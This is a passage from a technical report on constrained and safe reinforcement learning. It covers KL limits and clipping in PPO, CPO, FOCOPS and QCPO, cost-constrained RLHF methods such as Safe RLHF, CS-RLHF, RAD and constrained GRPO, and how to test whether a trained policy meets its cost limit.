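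Most code limits the mean KL divergence over the states in a batch, which can hide a large change in a few states. If the policy stays the same in 99% of states and has a KL divergence of 2 in the other 1%, the mean is 0.02. In the states that changed, the action's mean has moved by 1.0, or two standard deviations. Those could be the states where the robot is close to an obstacle.

### The improvement bound

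TRPO, PPO's predecessor, rests on a theorem about how wrong the surrogate can be. Let L(new) be the old policy's return plus the discounted sum of the new policy's average advantages in the states that the old policy visits. Then

J(new) ≥ L(new) − C · (the largest KL(old‖new) in any state), with C = 4γ · max|A| / (1 − γ)²

The right-hand side equals J(old) if the policy doesn't change. Any policy that raises it above J(old) is therefore a real improvement.

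Jung and colleagues adapt the proof to quantiles in their paper on QCPO, and it has three steps:

1. Run both policies side by side, matched so that they choose different actions with probability at most α in each state. After t steps, they have differed at least once with probability at most 1 − (1 − α)^t. For α = 0.01, that is 63% after 100 steps.
2. Until they differ, both policies visit the same states, so the surrogate is exact. Afterwards, its error at each step is at most 4α · max|A|.
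3. Adding up the errors with their discounts gives at most 4α²γ · max|A| / (1 − γ)². The matching can keep α² at or below the largest KL divergence in any state, which gives the bound.

With γ = 0.99 and advantages between −1 and 1, C is 4 × 0.99 / 0.0001 = 39,600. For a KL divergence of 0.02, the bound subtracts 792. But the return in this problem can't fall by more than 100, because the new policy loses at most 1 per step and the discount weights add up to 100, so the bound gives no information about an update of ordinary size.

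The bound is informative for tiny updates. The surrogate can rise by at most 100 · √(2 · KL), and this maximum gain exceeds the penalty by the most when the KL divergence is about 0.000003. Such an update moves the action's mean by 0.0013 instead of 0.1 and guarantees an improvement of at most 0.13, so training at this pace would take far too long.

TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a limit on the mean KL divergence. Schulman and colleagues explain that a single penalty coefficient rarely works well across different problems, or even throughout one training run. The limit allows steps large enough to be useful, but the guarantee no longer holds, because the chosen limit is much looser than the theorem requires and applies to the mean over states instead of the maximum.

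### Penalties and stopping rules

PPO can use a KL penalty instead of the clip, or in addition to it. Schulman and colleagues' version maximises the batch average of

ρA − β · KL(old‖new)

and adjusts β after each batch. If the mean KL divergence is more than 1.5 times its target, β doubles. If it is less than the target divided by 1.5, β halves. With a target of 0.01, β stays the same between 0.0067 and 0.015.

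If one update reaches a KL divergence of 0.04, β doubles for the next batch, but PPO still keeps the policy that moved too far. Schulman and colleagues report that such updates are rare and that β adapts quickly. Under a cost limit, a rise in λ makes the combined advantage A_r − λA_c larger if the code does not normalise it. The same β then allows larger steps until it has doubled enough times to compensate.

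Early stopping at a KL threshold, as in OpenAI's code, is simpler, but it does not undo the step that crosses the threshold. It also applies regardless of what the update is doing, so it can interrupt one that was bringing the cost back under its limit.

*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (Sun, Khairy and colleagues, 2024) combines early stopping with the clip. Its PPO agent sets the power output of a simulated nuclear reactor to follow demand while keeping two coolant temperatures within bounds. In a simplified simulator, the agent broke the bounds 0.15% of the time, compared with 0.33% with the best fixed cost penalty. The comparison varied the cost penalty but not the stopping rule, so it doesn't show how much early stopping helped.

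Sun and colleagues limited how much each action could differ from the previous one, but in a more detailed simulator the agent's actions still began to oscillate when a temperature approached its bound. A KL limit on updates would not address this, because it compares two policies in the same state, and the oscillation came from one policy acting at successive moments.

A stopping rule also needs a good estimate of the KL divergence. The average of −log ρ over the sampled actions is a noisy estimate. If the true divergence is 0.02, each sample has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the average over a minibatch of 64 has a standard error of 0.025, which is larger than the divergence itself. The average of ρ − 1 − log ρ estimates the same divergence with a standard error of about 0.0035. For normal distributions, the means and standard deviations give the exact divergence in each state, so sampling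 actions is unnecessary.

### Clipping and penalties compared

The 2017 comparison of PPO with and without clipping also included KL penalties. The scores again run from 0 for a random policy to 1 for the best result.

| Method | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No clip or penalty | | −0.39 |
| Clip | ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clip | ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clip | ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive penalty | target 0.003 | 0.68 |
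| Adaptive penalty | target 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Adaptive penalty | target 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Fixed penalty | β = 0.3 | 0.62 |
| Fixed penalty | β = 1 | 0.71 |
| Fixed penalty | β = 3 | 0.72 |
| Fixed penalty | β = 10 | 0.69 |

This table helped make clipping the default, but it is weak evidence that clipping is better than a penalty. The best clipped version scored 0.08 higher than the best adaptive penalty, while changing ε from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the score by 0.12. The best fixed penalty came within 0.02 of the best adaptive one, although Schulman and colleagues argue that a fixed coefficient is not enough.

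The fixed coefficients are also far below the theoretical value. PPO's loss averages over time steps instead of taking a discounted sum, which divides the theoretical coefficient of 39,600 by 100. The result, 396, is still about forty times the largest value in the table.

Later work, including experiments without clipping by Engstrom and colleagues, further weakened the case for clipping. For language models, *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) reports that the gradients of clipped PPO can fluctuate enough to make training collapse, and that adding a KL penalty does not reliably prevent this.

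The paper's alternative uses the fact that the penalised problem has a known solution. If the penalty is β · KL(new‖old), the best policy in each state is proportional to

π_old(a|s) · exp(A(s, a)/β)

The method computes this target and trains the network to match it, as in ordinary supervised learning. In the paper's experiments, it trained more stably and scored higher than conventional reinforcement learning methods. The improvement may not carry over to robots, because the main experiments had an advantage estimate for every possible next token, while PPO on a robot has one only for the action the robot took.

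### CPO and FOCOPS: KL limits with a cost constraint

Constrained policy optimization (CPO, 2017) adds a cost limit to TRPO's update. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, describe the problem that it solves for each batch:

- maximise the new policy's average reward advantage
- keep J_c(old) + (average cost advantage) / (1 − γ) at or below d
- keep the mean KL(new‖old) at or below δ

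If the old policy has a discounted cost of 24, the limit is 25 and γ = 0.99, the average cost advantage may be at most 0.01. If the old policy's cost is 30, the average must be −0.05 or lower, and there may be no policy within the KL limit that achieves this. In that case, CPO takes a recovery step to reduce the cost.

CPO uses linear approximations of the reward and cost and a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence. Computing the update then requires the inverse of a matrix with one row and one column for each weight in the network, and CPO approximates that inverse too. Zhang and colleagues point out that the errors from these approximations, together with sampling noise, can push the new policy over the cost limit.

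If the old policy is feasible and the update solves the problem exactly, the new policy's discounted cost is at most

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²

where ε_C is the size of the new policy's average cost advantage in the state where it is largest. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.1, the cost could exceed its limit by 140. When the limit is 25, this guarantee is too loose to be useful. It also applies afresh to each update, which is more than PPO-Lagrangian offers.

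FOCOPS, the method of Zhang and colleagues, avoids the matrix. It first solves the problem for an unrestricted policy, which gives the same kind of target as before:

π_old(a|s) · exp((A_r − λA_c)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1

Zhang and colleagues write λ where this report writes β, and ν where it writes λ. Suppose the old policy turns left with probability 0.2, and the reward advantages are +4 for left and −1 for right. With β = 1.5 and no cost term, the target policy turns left with probability 0.88. If the cost advantages are also +4 and −1, that probability falls to 0.57 when the cost multiplier λ is 0.5. At λ = 1, the reward and cost terms cancel, and the target policy equals the old one.

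FOCOPS then moves the network towards the target by gradient descent. Up to a constant factor, the gradient is that of

−ρ(A_r − λA_c) + β · KL(new‖old)

This is PPO's unclipped surrogate with the combined advantage and a fixed KL penalty, so it is easy to implement from existing PPO-Lagrangian code. The multiplier λ rises and falls with the measured cost, as in PPO-Lagrangian. In theory β should also change from batch to batch, but calculating it is impractical, so Zhang and colleagues tune it and then hold it constant. They found that 1.5 worked best and that other values lowered performance by 7.4% on average.

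The penalty alone doesn't keep the new policy close to the old one. In the example with λ = 0.5, the target's KL divergence from the old policy is 0.33, many times a typical limit. FOCOPS therefore also stops the update when the mean KL divergence exceeds δ, and it ignores any state where the divergence is above δ. The per-state filter can exclude changes that clipping misses. When the car stops swerving, the ratio for braking stays at 1, but the state is excluded because its divergence of 0.35 is above δ.

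When the policy has moved too far at a state, the FOCOPS filter removes the whole gradient for that state, including the part of the penalty that would pull the policy back. Only updates for other states can then correct it. PPO's clip avoids the equivalent problem by taking a minimum.

Zhang and colleagues compared four methods on six robots with a speed limit and on two tasks that require moving in a circle, with ten runs each. TRPO-Lagrangian adds a multiplier on cost to TRPO. The table gives the reward on six of the tasks, with the average cost in brackets.

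| Task (cost limit) | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (103.1) | 1,291 (98.8) | 1,586 (107.8) | 1,406 (100.3) | 1,830 (102.8) |
| HalfCheetah (152.0) | 1,141 (151.5) | 1,622 (164.9) | 1,471 (150.1) | 1,612 (152.4) |
| Hopper (82.8) | 1,434 (81.3) | 750 (87.6) | 1,167 (80.4) | 1,953 (81.8) |
| Humanoid (20.1) | 471 (18.9) | 4,062 (19.2) | 3,953 (15.8) | 4,530 (18.6) |
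| Walker2d (81.9) | 2,074 (81.7) | 1,153 (80.8) | 1,040 (78.1) | 2,486 (81.3) |
| Ant-Circle (50) | 637 (50.4) | 417 (50.4) | 391 (50.0) | 966 (49.9) |

FOCOPS had the highest reward on every task except HalfCheetah, where TRPO-Lagrangian had a slightly higher reward but exceeded the cost limit by nearly 9%. CPO was the only method whose average cost stayed at or below the limit on all eight tasks, but its reward was often much lower.

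An explicit KL limit did not consistently beat the clip. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian each earned more than eight times as much as PPO-Lagrangian on Humanoid and also beat it on Ant and HalfCheetah, but PPO-Lagrangian beat them on the other five tasks. FOCOPS beat PPO-Lagrangian on every task, but it differs in both its penalty and its filter, so these results can't show which difference helped.

FOCOPS's designers ran this comparison, but the method also did well on HalfCheetah in tests by Belouadah and colleagues, which gives it some independent support.

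### Why a quantile makes closeness more important

When average cost is limited, a KL limit serves only to keep the states that the new policy visits similar to those that the old policy visited, because the surrogate uses the old policy's states. The cost of each action in each state stays the same when the policy changes.

A quantile has no such fixed cost per action. QCPO's additional cost c̃ depends on the policy, but QCPO computes it under the old policy, so it becomes outdated during the update. Theorem 3 of Jung and colleagues bounds the resulting error in the quantile by

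ζR / ((1 − ζ)(1 − γ)) + C_u · δ / (1 − γ)

Here δ is an upper bound on KL(old‖new) in every state, and C_u measures how fast c̃ changes with the policy. The first term comes from treating the cost distribution as nearly straight around the quantile, where R is the width of that region and ζ is the deviation from a straight line. No KL limit can reduce this term. The second term comes from holding c̃ fixed. With γ = 0.99, C_u = 1 and δ = 0.02, the second term is 2, a substantial error for a cost limit of 15.

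The second term relies on QCPO's unrealistic assumption that c̃ changes in proportion to the KL divergence. The example of two routes with mean costs of 4 and 6 shows the consequence for the 0.9-quantile.

| Probability of route A | KL(old‖new) | Actual change in the quantile | Prediction with c̃ fixed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.02 | −0.48 | −1.09 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 to 0.51 | 0.0002 | −0.047 | −0.109 | 0.062 |

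The KL divergence is a hundred times smaller in the second row, but the gap is only ten times smaller. In this example the error therefore shrinks with the square root of the KL divergence, so halving the error requires a KL limit one quarter as large.

The prediction is also 2.3 times the actual change in both rows, so a stricter KL limit reduces the absolute error but leaves the gradient wrong by the same factor. QCPO's code instead uses a weighted error, which avoids most of this problem but falls outside Theorem 3.

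### What QCPO's guarantee covers

Theorem 4 extends the TRPO bound to QCPO's Lagrangian, the return minus λ times the quantile's excess over its limit. For a fixed λ, an update improves the Lagrangian by at least the rise in the surrogate, minus a KL penalty, minus an approximation loss. The coefficient of the penalty is

4γ(a_r + λa_q)/(1 − γ)² + λγR/(1 − γ)² + λC_u/(1 − γ)

where a_r and a_q are the largest absolute advantages for reward and for the quantile. Set γ to 0.99 and a_r, a_q, R and C_u to 1. The coefficient is then 39,600 + 49,600λ. At λ = 5, the three terms are 237,600, 49,500 and 500, which add up to 287,600, more than seven times the coefficient for reward alone.

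Most of this increase occurs because a larger λ makes the combined advantages larger, so the penalty must grow to have the same effect. Dividing the objective by 1 + λ reduces the coefficient at λ = 5 to 47,900, only 21% more than at λ = 0. A fixed penalty coefficient is therefore more defensible if the code normalises the combined advantage.

The approximation loss is a more serious problem, because it remains however little the policy changes. It is

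λ(2 − γ)R/(1 − γ)² · ζ/(1 − ζ)

With λ = 5 and ζ = 0.09, a plausible value for exponential costs, the loss is about 5,000. The surrogate can rise by little more than 600, since the combined advantage is at most 6 per step and the discounted steps add up to 100. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee improvement for any update unless ζ is below about 0.01.

QCPO's theorem penalises the largest KL divergence across states, but the implemented policy loss has no KL term. The implementation uses only PPO's clip, with ε = 0.1, and updates the networks eight times on each batch. The resulting clip range for the probability ratio, 0.9 to 1.1, is narrower than usual and probably keeps most updates small, but it doesn't bound the KL divergence. The theorem also assumes exact advantages, whereas the code estimates them with a critic and a fitted Weibull curve.

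The guarantee therefore applies to an idealised algorithm that is similar to QCPO but not identical. Even for that algorithm, it covers the Lagrangian rather than the constraint, whereas CPO's bound applies to the cost itself. If an update raises the return by 6 and the quantile by 1, the Lagrangian improves by 1 at λ = 5, even though the policy has become riskier and may have exceeded its limit.

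Adding early stopping to QCPO would take only a few lines of code, because its policy is a normal distribution, which makes the KL divergence in each visited state easy to compute exactly. Tracking the largest divergence in the batch as well as the mean would also help, since the theorem depends on the maximum and outages may come from rare states. These checks would show when the quantile advantages are too outdated to justify another pass, but they would not restore the guarantee.

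## Applying the constrained losses to language models

Adding a cost limit when training language models with PPO requires few changes to the losses. The bigger changes are in how costs are measured and which policy changes are penalised. A simulator records each collision, but for text another neural network has to assess whether the output is harmful. A language model is also fluent before reinforcement learning starts, so training penalises drift from that starting model as well as large steps away from the old policy.

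### A response as an episode

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The prompt and the tokens so far form the state, the next token is the action, and the complete response is the episode. When the response ends, a reward model scores how helpful it is and a cost model scores how harmful it is. Both scores go to the last token, and all earlier tokens get zero.

The critics make up for this by predicting the final scores from the unfinished response. Suppose the cost critic predicts −2 after a polite opening and +3 once the response starts explaining a fraud. The cost advantages of the tokens in between add up to 5 if there is no discounting and the trace decay is 0. PPO therefore discourages those tokens and not the opening.

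### Learning what is helpful and what is harmful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses. If annotators give only one ranking, they have to weigh helpfulness against harm themselves. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers instead marked each response as safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm, and then ranked pairs once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% for a single overall ranking.

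The reward model R minimises

−log σ(R(better) − R(worse)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If the better response scores 2 higher, the model gives it an 88% chance of being preferred. The preference loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged, and a cost limit would be meaningless. The loss for the cost model C therefore includes an extra term for each response, −log σ(C) if it is harmful and −log σ(−C) if it is harmless, which puts the boundary between safe and unsafe at zero.

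Unlike a robot's collision count, the cost of a language model's response can be negative. Dai and colleagues first state the constraint as a cost of at most 0 for every response, but they train with a limit on the average cost. That limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. A model whose responses cost −5 in 97% of cases and +20 in the other 3% has an average cost of −4.25, which meets both limits because the very safe responses offset the harmful ones.

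### The clipped losses and the multiplier

Safe RLHF is PPO-Lagrangian with one advantage per token for reward and one for cost. It clips the two separately, with ε = 0.1, and maximises

(clipped reward term − λ · clipped cost term) / (1 + λ)

The printed formulas use a minimum in both terms, but an implementation should use a maximum in the cost term. The formula of Lou and colleagues contains the same mistake.

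The multiplier follows an unusual rule:

log λ ← log λ + αλ · (average cost − limit)

This keeps λ positive, but λ moves very slowly when it is small and very fast when it is large. Suppose the average cost stays 1 above its limit and α = 0.04, the value in the second and third rounds. Then λ needs about 225 updates to rise from 0.1 to 1, 13 more to reach 2, and another 12 to pass 18. A long safe period can therefore shrink λ so much that the model has almost no protection when costs start to rise. Dividing by 1 + λ, as in PID-Lagrangian PPO, limits the harm from a large λ.

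### Two anchors: the old policy and the reference policy

The clip, or a KL penalty to the old policy, limits one update. After the update the new policy becomes the old one, so this anchor moves along with training. The reference policy is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. Its penalty subtracts

β · log(π(token) / π_ref(token))

from the reward of each token, where π_ref is the reference policy. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the total is β times the KL divergence from the reference.

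Small policy updates in the same direction add up quickly, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance. Suppose the reference begins a response with a refusal 1% of the time. Starting from the reference, about 60 updates, each with a KL divergence of only 0.001, can raise the policy's refusal rate to 99%. These divergences add up to 0.06, but the policy's divergence from the reference is 4.5. Clipping doesn't prevent this. Even if every probability ratio stays below 1.1, 24 batches can raise a token's probability from 1% to almost 10%.

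The reference penalty also changes which policy is optimal. For a fixed λ, as Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, set out, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref · exp((r − λc)/β)

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The first scores 1.0 on r − λc and has probability 0.1 under the reference policy, while the second scores 0.8 and has probability 0.9. With a KL penalty to the reference policy weighted by β = 0.1, the best policy chooses the first response 45% of the time. Without the penalty, it would always choose the first response. A KL penalty to the old policy slows convergence to the best policy but doesn't change which policy is best.

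The KL penalty also makes the average cost change smoothly with λ, so a fixed λ can hold the cost at its limit. In the earlier example of a fast route that costs 30 and earns 6 more reward, the best policy jumped from one route to the other at λ = 0.2. If a reference policy chooses each route half the time and β = 1, the average cost instead falls from 17 at λ = 0.19 to 15 at 0.2 and 13 at 0.21.

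The KL penalty allows more drift from the reference when β is smaller. The optimal policy scores at least as well as the reference on the penalised objective, so its KL divergence from the reference is at most its gain in r − λc divided by β. With β = 0.1, a gain of 5 permits a divergence of up to 50. Safe RLHF also replaces the reference at the start of each round with the model from the previous round, so drift can accumulate over the three rounds.

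**Placement of the penalty.** Safe RLHF subtracts half of the reference penalty from the reward and adds the other half to the cost. After the division by 1 + λ, the penalty's weight is (β/2 + λβ/2)/(1 + λ) = β/2 for any λ. For β = 0.1, the table compares this weight with the weight when the whole penalty is in the reward before the division.

| λ | Weight on reward | Weight on cost | Penalty, split in half | Penalty, all in reward |
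|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

At λ = 9, splitting the KL penalty equally between the reward and the cost makes it five times as strong as it would otherwise be. This protects the model's fluency when λ is high, but slows the removal of harmful behaviour. The update to λ uses only the cost model's scores, so drift from the reference model doesn't count as harm.

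Du and colleagues avoid PPO by using the formula for the best policy. They first train a model directly on the helpfulness preferences, then train a second model on the harmlessness preferences, using the first for information about reward. This method needs no separate reward or cost model.

### What Safe RLHF achieved and what later work found

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot from 2023. Over three rounds of training, the share of responses to their test prompts that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher for helpfulness, which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons with the original. These gains reflect the whole procedure, because each round also added new preference data and, from the second round, prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers.

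To test the multiplier, Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. GPT-4 judged all of them worse than Safe RLHF on the balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, though weights of 1 and 2 came closest. They tried no other weights between 0.5 and 5, so a better fixed weight may exist, but the experiment shows that the multiplier avoided a search over fixed weights.

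*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) repeated Safe RLHF on a newer model, Qwen2.5-3B, using *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. The share of responses judged safe by the cost model used in training rose from 55% to 93%. On HarmBench, a separate set of adversarial prompts, GPT-4o-mini judged the trained model's response less harmful than the starting model's in 68% of comparisons and more harmful in 11.5%. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to models that take images as input, and reports improvements of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness.

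*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words. For example, it classed as unsafe a response that advised against social engineering and called it dangerous and unethical. On XSTest, a benchmark that mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones containing such words, the cost model scored 0.07 on Safe RLHF's responses, while human judges scored 0.89. Dai and colleagues had measured about 85% accuracy on their own data. The score of 0.07 suggests that the cost model classed nearly every response as unsafe, which could result from a mismatched threshold as well as from a reaction to alarming words.

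Pandit and colleagues also argue that the rankings can push a safe response's cost above zero, because five responses give ten pairs but only five safety labels. However, Dai and colleagues' published loss includes both labels for every pair, so the number of label terms grows as fast as the number of rankings. If two responses are safe and the milder one has a cost of −0.9, the ranking term raises the other's cost and its label term lowers it, and the two balance at −0.45, which is still safe.

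### CS-RLHF: a fixed penalty above the limit

CS-RLHF, the method of Pandit and colleagues, changes the cost model to a classifier that scores responses from 0 to 1, trained on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe. It also replaces the adaptive multiplier with P3O's hinge penalty, which multiplies any excess of average cost over the limit by a fixed λ. PPO trains the policy, and a separate term penalises KL divergence from the reference policy, with a weight β that doesn't change with λ.

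The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem. If rewards never exceed R_max in absolute value and the best feasible policy has a non-negative average reward, the optimal policy's average cost exceeds the limit by at most R_max/λ. Without the second assumption, the bound is twice as large. For R_max = 10 and λ = 30, the bound is 0.33 with that assumption and 0.67 without it, on a cost scale that ends at 1. The theorem limits only the average cost, leaves out the reference penalty and applies only to the exact optimum, which PPO isn't guaranteed to find.

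Human judges compared CS-RLHF with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. Counting ties as half a win, CS-RLHF won 59% of comparisons on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness. On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, CS-RLHF gave 106 safe responses and Safe RLHF gave 22. CS-RLHF's own cost model classified these responses as safe or unsafe, so the human comparison is better evidence.

The gain could come from the new cost model, the new penalty or both, and Pandit and colleagues leave that question to future work. Their one test of the penalty compares a fixed λ of 30 with a λ that varies between 3 and 10. With the fixed penalty, every response was safe by the cost model's standard, but many were much less helpful. Since the fixed λ was also at least three times as large as the varying one, the test can't show whether keeping it fixed helped.

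### Raising the worst responses: CVaR objectives

Risk-averse RLHF, which Chaudhary and colleagues proposed in 2024, maximises the average score of the worst responses to each prompt instead of limiting the average cost. The score is the reward minus the reference penalty, with no separate cost, limit or multiplier. The method samples responses, ranks them by score and trains on the lowest-scoring ones. The designer sets how risk-averse the training is by choosing α, the share of responses that counts as the tail (1 − u in the earlier notation).

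Choosing α before training is awkward, because a medical assistant and a writing assistant need different values. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model that takes α as an input, so the user can set it afterwards. A second network predicts a threshold η for each prompt and α. A response with score G then counts as

η − max(0, η − G)/α

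With η = 2 and α = 0.1, a response that scores 3 counts as 2, and one that scores 1 counts as −8. The threshold η follows the same rule as in CVaR-PPO. The policy update can use PPO or REINFORCE, a policy gradient method without clipping.

Because the reference penalty is inside G, it affects only responses in the tail. With β = 0.1, a response with a reward of 10 can become exp(80) times as likely as under the reference policy before G drops to the threshold of 2. The penalty therefore barely limits how far the policy moves from the reference on good responses, which weakens its protection against errors in the reward model.

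Liu and colleagues tested Pythia models with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They report that the single model performed about as well as models each trained for one α, and that feeding α into the network's weights worked more reliably than writing it in the prompt. This CVaR averages over the worst responses to each prompt and then over prompts, so a prompt that nearly always leads to harm can still have little effect on the result if it is rare.

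### RAD: comparing whole cost distributions

RAD (risk-sensitive alignment via dominance), the method of Chittepu and colleagues, compares the new model's costs with the reference's at every quantile. If the new model's cost is no higher at any quantile, the reference's costs stochastically dominate its own. RAD's constraint adds up the improvements:

∫ w(q) · max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q(q)) dq ≥ κ

where Q(q) is the q-quantile of the new model's costs, Q_ref(q) that of the reference, and w a weighting function. Equal weights treat all quantiles alike, and putting all the weight on the top tenth gives a CVaR version.

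The constraint doesn't count quantiles that get worse. Suppose the reference always costs 0, and the new model costs −12 in 90% of responses and +50 in the rest. With equal weights, the integral is 10.8, so the model satisfies the constraint at the κ of 10 that Chittepu and colleagues use. Its average cost is −5.8, which would break the corresponding limit of −10 on the mean. RAD's constraint with equal weights is therefore weaker than the average limit it is meant to improve on. The CVaR version rules out this model because the costliest tenth of its responses has got worse. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee needs every quantile to be no worse than before, but the constraint doesn't enforce this.

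RAD computes the quantile gaps by optimal transport, which finds how to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement of probability. When costs are single numbers, this amounts to sorting both sets and comparing them in order. A small smoothing term makes the result differentiable.

RAD's printed gradient leaves out the density of costs at each quantile. The same omission is harmless in TQPO, the quantile method for robots, because TQPO uses a single quantile. RAD adds up many quantiles with different densities, so leaving the densities out changes the quantiles' relative weights. Take four responses with costs of −5, −4, −3 and 60. If every quantile has improved and the weights are equal, the printed gradient scores them λ, 0.75λ, 0.5λ and 0.25λ. The last response would get the same score if it cost −2, so the method responds to the ranking of the costs and not to the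 size of the costs, which matters most in the tail.

RAD trains with REINFORCE instead of PPO. It samples two responses per prompt and subtracts each response's score from the other's, so it needs no critic. It puts the whole reference penalty into the reward. Training took two GPUs, compared with four for Safe RLHF. The table gives results for four of the seven weightings, averaged over three runs. The safe shares come from the cost model used in training, and the last two columns compare each version with Safe RLHF on HarmBench.

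| Method | Safe responses | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | | |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, 0.9-quantile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

The versions that emphasise the tail without relying on a single quantile did best, although the CVaR version was less helpful than Safe RLHF and had a higher average cost. The margins on HarmBench are modest, and the two methods differ in both training algorithm and constraint. Training Safe RLHF with REINFORCE would show how much of the difference is due to the dominance constraint.

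### Training without a critic

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipped surrogate but removes the value loss. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of each is

(its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

The group mean replaces the critic's prediction for the prompt, but not its predictions for unfinished responses. Every token in a response therefore gets the same advantage, so penalising one harmful sentence also discourages the harmless ones around it.

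*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds costs and multipliers to group relative policy optimisation. Its costs are indicators, equal to 1 if a response breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, so safe responses can't offset harmful ones. The average cost is the probability of a violation, so limiting the average also limits that probability.

The method standardises reward and cost separately within each group, then combines them with λ. Combining first is safer for PPO, because one divisor then applies to the whole batch. GRPO divides by each group's own standard deviation, so combining first can cancel λ. Suppose four responses earn the same reward and one breaks a rule, which has a cost of 1. After subtracting the shared reward, the combined scores are 0, 0, 0 and −λ. Standardising them gives 0.58 three times and −1.73, whether λ is 0.1 or 10. Standardising before combining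 keeps the cost part proportional to λ.

Separate standardisation still makes the penalty depend on how common violations are. With eight responses, the gap between a violation and a safe response is 3.0λ if one response breaks the rule and 2λ if four do. At a violation rate of 2%, 85% of groups of eight contain no violation, so their cost advantages are all zero and raising λ has no effect in those groups.

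Two applications from 2026 show how much the safeguards vary. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot model that takes images and instructions as input, using experience simulated by a learned world model. It sets the coefficient of the reference penalty to zero and relies on the clip, so nothing in its loss limits drift over the whole run. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) applies constrained GRPO to agents that make clinical decisions, with one multiplier for safety and one for the cost of diagnostic tests. Missed emergencies would drive the safety multiplier high enough to destabilise training, so the code caps it at 6. At the cap, the multiplier acts as a fixed penalty weight, and further violations no longer raise it. The paper therefore claims no hard guarantee and reports the measured safety levels instead.

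## Testing whether the constraint holds

None of these methods, as implemented in practice, guarantees that the trained policy will meet its cost limit, so the policy has to be tested. The average cost in the training log can't replace this test because it mixes the costs of many successive policies, some too risky and some too cautious.

### Measuring one policy

To test the constraint, the designer stops training the network, runs it in new episodes and records the return and total cost of each one. The designer should report the average return, mean cost, outage probability and CVaR separately, because a good value for one is little evidence that the others are good. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports results for a simulated car trained with PPO-Lagrangian. Over 1,200 test episodes the mean cost was 36.1, but only 20.8% of episodes counted as violations and 13.2%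 as catastrophes, so about a fifth of the episodes probably accounted for most of the cost.

Researchers should also report how the policy chose its actions. PPO samples actions during training, while many test programs take the most probable action instead, which can greatly change the mean cost. In the earlier example, the fast route costs 30, the slow route costs 0, and the limit on average cost is 15. A policy that takes the fast route with probability 0.49 has a mean cost of 14.7 if it samples its actions and 0 if it always takes the most probable one. At a probability of 0.51, the mean cost is 15.3 with sampling and 30 without. The test should use whichever version the designer means to deploy.

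Test episodes also need to run to their normal end. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, the benchmark page of a code library for safe reinforcement learning, lists a cost of exactly 25.00, with no spread, for a PPO variant called PPOEarlyTerminated on five of eight navigation tasks. The limit was 25, so the episodes presumably stopped when they reached it. Stopping early is a fair test only if the real robot would also shut down at the limit.

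Many people save several versions of the policy during training and keep the one that looks safest. The episodes used to make this choice can't also serve as the final test. Suppose ten saved policies each have a 10% probability of an outage per episode, and each runs for ten episodes. There is a 99% chance that at least one of them shows no outages, even though all ten are equally unsafe. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by choosing a policy using ten episodes and then testing it on 1,000 others.

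### Violations during training

A policy can meet its cost limit at the end of training after exceeding it for most of training. This may not matter in a simulator, but a robot that learns in a real building can cause damage while it trains. *CRAX* measures these violations by averaging the excess over the limit throughout training and dividing by the limit. If the limit is 25 and the cost is 50 for half of training and 20 for the rest, the result is 0.5, because costs below the limit count as zero excess. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports the rate and size of violations during training separately, which distinguishes frequent small excesses from rare large ones.

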